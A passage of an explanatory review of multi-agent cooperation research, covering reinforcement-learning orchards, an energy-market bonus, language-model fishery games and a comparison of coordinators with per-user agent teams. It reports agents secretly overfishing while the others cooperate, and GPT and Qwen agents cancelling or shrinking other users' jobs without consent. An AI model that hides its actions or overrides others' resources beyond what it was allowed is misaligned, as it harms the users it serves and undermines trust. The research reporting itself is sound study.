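Walls made selfish agents much more robust. On the map where a single agent could defend a room of apples, selfish V-MPO agents earned 99.4 among themselves and 91.4 with six strangers, while prosocial ones earned 26.1 and 16.3. The strangers were less destructive on this map because they also harvested sustainably if they controlled a room, but the result still fits Perolat and colleagues' finding that an agent with its own territory has a selfish reason to preserve it.

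### Cooperation that depends on the partner

Prosocial agents fared better in a later version of the tests. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) found that these agents still did worse than selfish agents overall, but did best in the open orchard. The researchers conclude that to do well everywhere, an agent would have to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances.

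*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes one way to train such an agent. The method adds a term to the learning update that multiplies two numbers: how much better or worse than expected the agent has done so far, and how much better or worse than expected another agent does after the current action. If these are +0.5 and +0.4, the product is +0.2 and the action becomes more likely. If the agent has done badly and the numbers are −0.5 and +0.4, the product is −0.2 and the agent becomes less likely to help the other agent. Training requires estimates of the other agents' returns as well as the agent's own history.

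The researchers put five copies of a trained agent in the open orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and a selfish baseline agent scores 1, the trained agent averaged 1.63, and no other method averaged more than 0.94. The copies kept more patches alive for longer than agents trained with PPO, whether on their own rewards or on the group's total. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

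The same method works on language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used it to train a small model in several two-player games. In one game, agents that always cooperated earned 68.3 against defectors, which earned 141.7. The trained agents mostly protected themselves against defectors, but they also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7.

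### Taking turns on a power grid

Owners have less reason to remove a social term that also lowers their own costs. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies such a case, where software agents schedule household appliances and electricity costs more when many appliances run at once.

Suppose two households want to start an appliance at the same time. If both do, each pays \$500. If one waits until the second half of the day, the other pays only \$250, while the one that waits pays \$250 for electricity and bears \$300 of inconvenience. Waiting therefore costs a household \$50 more than starting when the other does, so neither waits, although their combined cost would fall from \$1,000 to \$800 if one did. If they took turns waiting, each household's cost would average \$400 a day. In simulations with six households, the highest cost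 under selfish learning was more than double the highest cost under central scheduling.

Perera and colleagues give an agent a bonus when three conditions hold:

- it has cooperated, by accepting a higher cost than its best available schedule and so lowering the price for others;
- its own cost is below its recent average;
- the population's cost is also below average.

The bonus is

$$I = \frac{\Omega \times \text{cost of cooperation}}{\text{agent's total cost}},$$

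where $\Omega$ is a large constant. In the example, a household that takes turns for two days gives up \$50 on the day it waits and pays \$800 in total. With $\Omega = 1{,}500$, as in the two-household training runs, its bonus is about 94. The agent needs only its own costs, total demand and prices, and never sees another household's preferences. Because of the second condition, it also earns nothing extra for sacrifices that leave its owner worse off than usual.

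The researchers simplified the game to see which outcome learning favours. A household that runs an appliance at the preferred time incurs a cost of 1 if the other household does the same and 0 if the other household moves to another time. A household that moves alone incurs a cost of $1+p$, where $p$ is between 0 and 1. In a repeated game with discount factor $\delta$, taking turns benefits both households if $p < \delta$.

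They then ran 1,000 simulations from random starting points with $p = 0.5$. Without the bonus, most populations remained congested at $\delta = 0.51$, and more learned to take turns at $\delta = 0.95$. With the bonus, the populations converged on taking turns at both values, which cuts the average cost by about 25%. In a learning experiment with four appliances, the bonus also led agents to the better of two equilibria more often, but the researchers give no rate.

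When only one of the two populations used the bonus, both still had lower costs than when neither did. But the benefits could be very uneven, because agents with the bonus were more likely to move first. The formulas for taking turns give the following discounted average costs for $p = 0.5$, against 1 if nobody moves:

| Discount factor | Household that moves first | Household that moves second |
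|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

An impatient household that adopts the bonus and always moves first saves about 1%, while its selfish neighbour saves 49%. If $\delta$ fell below $p$, the first mover would lose by cooperating. Perera and colleagues conclude that adoption is feasible but acknowledge that others can free-ride on it. Each owner would still prefer the neighbour to adopt first.

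Overuse is also easier to correct on the grid than in an orchard. The grid's capacity is available again the next day and the price reflects crowding immediately, whereas a stripped patch never recovers and there is no such signal beforehand. Despite the paper's title, its households are simulated. McKee and colleagues compared people with agents in their reputation experiment, but that comparison doesn't show how people would treat a restrained agent they could exploit.

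### Language models around a shared lake

Language-model agents face the same dilemma when they share a resource. In the next experiments, researchers gave the agents written instructions instead of training them with a social reward, so the results show how well the agents manage a commons but not whether the reward methods work.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) had groups of agents harvest a shared resource for up to 12 simulated months and discuss their harvests. With GPT-4o, the best model tested, the resource lasted all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. In another test, four agents settled into a routine for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. The survival rates are imprecise because each test had only 15 runs, five in each of three scenarios, so the fall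 was from eight runs to five.

In one successful run, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month, then cut back after the others discussed it. Even without a newcomer, agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could. But discussion can fail to protect the resource when an agent hides how much it takes. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) illustrates this with a fishery that collapses because one agent secretly overfishes while the others cooperate.

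Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, examined whether agents could develop their own rules. Ten agents fish in a lake that can hold $K = 300$ fish. If $R^+$ fish remain after a round, the next round begins with

$$R^+ + r R^+\left(1 - \frac{R^+}{K}\right).$$

This is logistic growth, which is slow when the lake is nearly empty or nearly full and fastest at 150 fish. The researchers used a harsh setting with $r = 0.2$ and a rich one with $r = 0.6$. At 150 fish, the lake produces 15 new fish per round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per agent.

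Each agent privately observes its own recent results, some other agents' results, the stock and the group's current rule. Its instructions do not explain how fish regrow. After choosing how hard to fish, it can fine another agent 10 units. Under the published parameters, fining costs the punisher nothing, which removes the usual reason to leave punishment to others. Agents then propose community rules and vote on them.

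Agents began with either an altruistic instruction, such as to preserve the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as to take as much as possible before others do. A run ended when the lake collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

| Model | Harsh setting | Rich setting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Longer survival with altruistic instructions | Often reached 50 rounds |
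| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Longer survival with altruistic instructions | About 30 rounds with either instruction |
| Smaller models | Early collapse with either instruction | Often longer survival with selfish instructions |

Altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes fished so little in the rich setting that an agent starved, so a short run does not always mean overfishing. With ten runs per condition, many differences were uncertain. In the harsh setting, the only two models that differed significantly were Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

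Gupta and colleagues then removed voting, information about others' success, or both for three of the models. Groups with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, groups that could only learn from others for 17.6, and groups that could only vote for 27.1. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for groups with both, so seeing who was doing well seems to have harmed groups that could vote. The researchers suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners, who in a fishery can be those who overfish. They did not run a similar comparison without punishment for the language models, but in simpler simulations with fixed rules, switching off punishment made the lake collapse faster.

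### One agent each or one agent for everyone

The planner methods assumed that one program could see and influence the whole group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much a group loses when each user has a separate agent instead. They tested up to five recent language models in 77 scenarios across four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario. In each setting, users competed for a limited resource: a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a clinic's appointments, or a joint order or booking. None of these resources regrows, so the experiment tests sharing but not depletion.

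The researchers compared a coordinator that served all users with teams that had one agent per user. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, with those for Claude Sonnet 5 in brackets, when team members could send messages.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% (32%) | 30% (12%) |
| Merge queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% (93%) | 81% (78%) |
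| Clinic | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% (74.2%) | 70.5% (65.3%) |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request about a group order or booking, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the team did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

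Larger teams often failed because their agents did not act. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Similarly, time-outs in Harvest can raise the harvest while harming the agents they remove.

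Conflicting interests explain at most part of the gap. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's, when the agents were instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. For group orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check that made an agent read its messages before committing. The agents honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the check.
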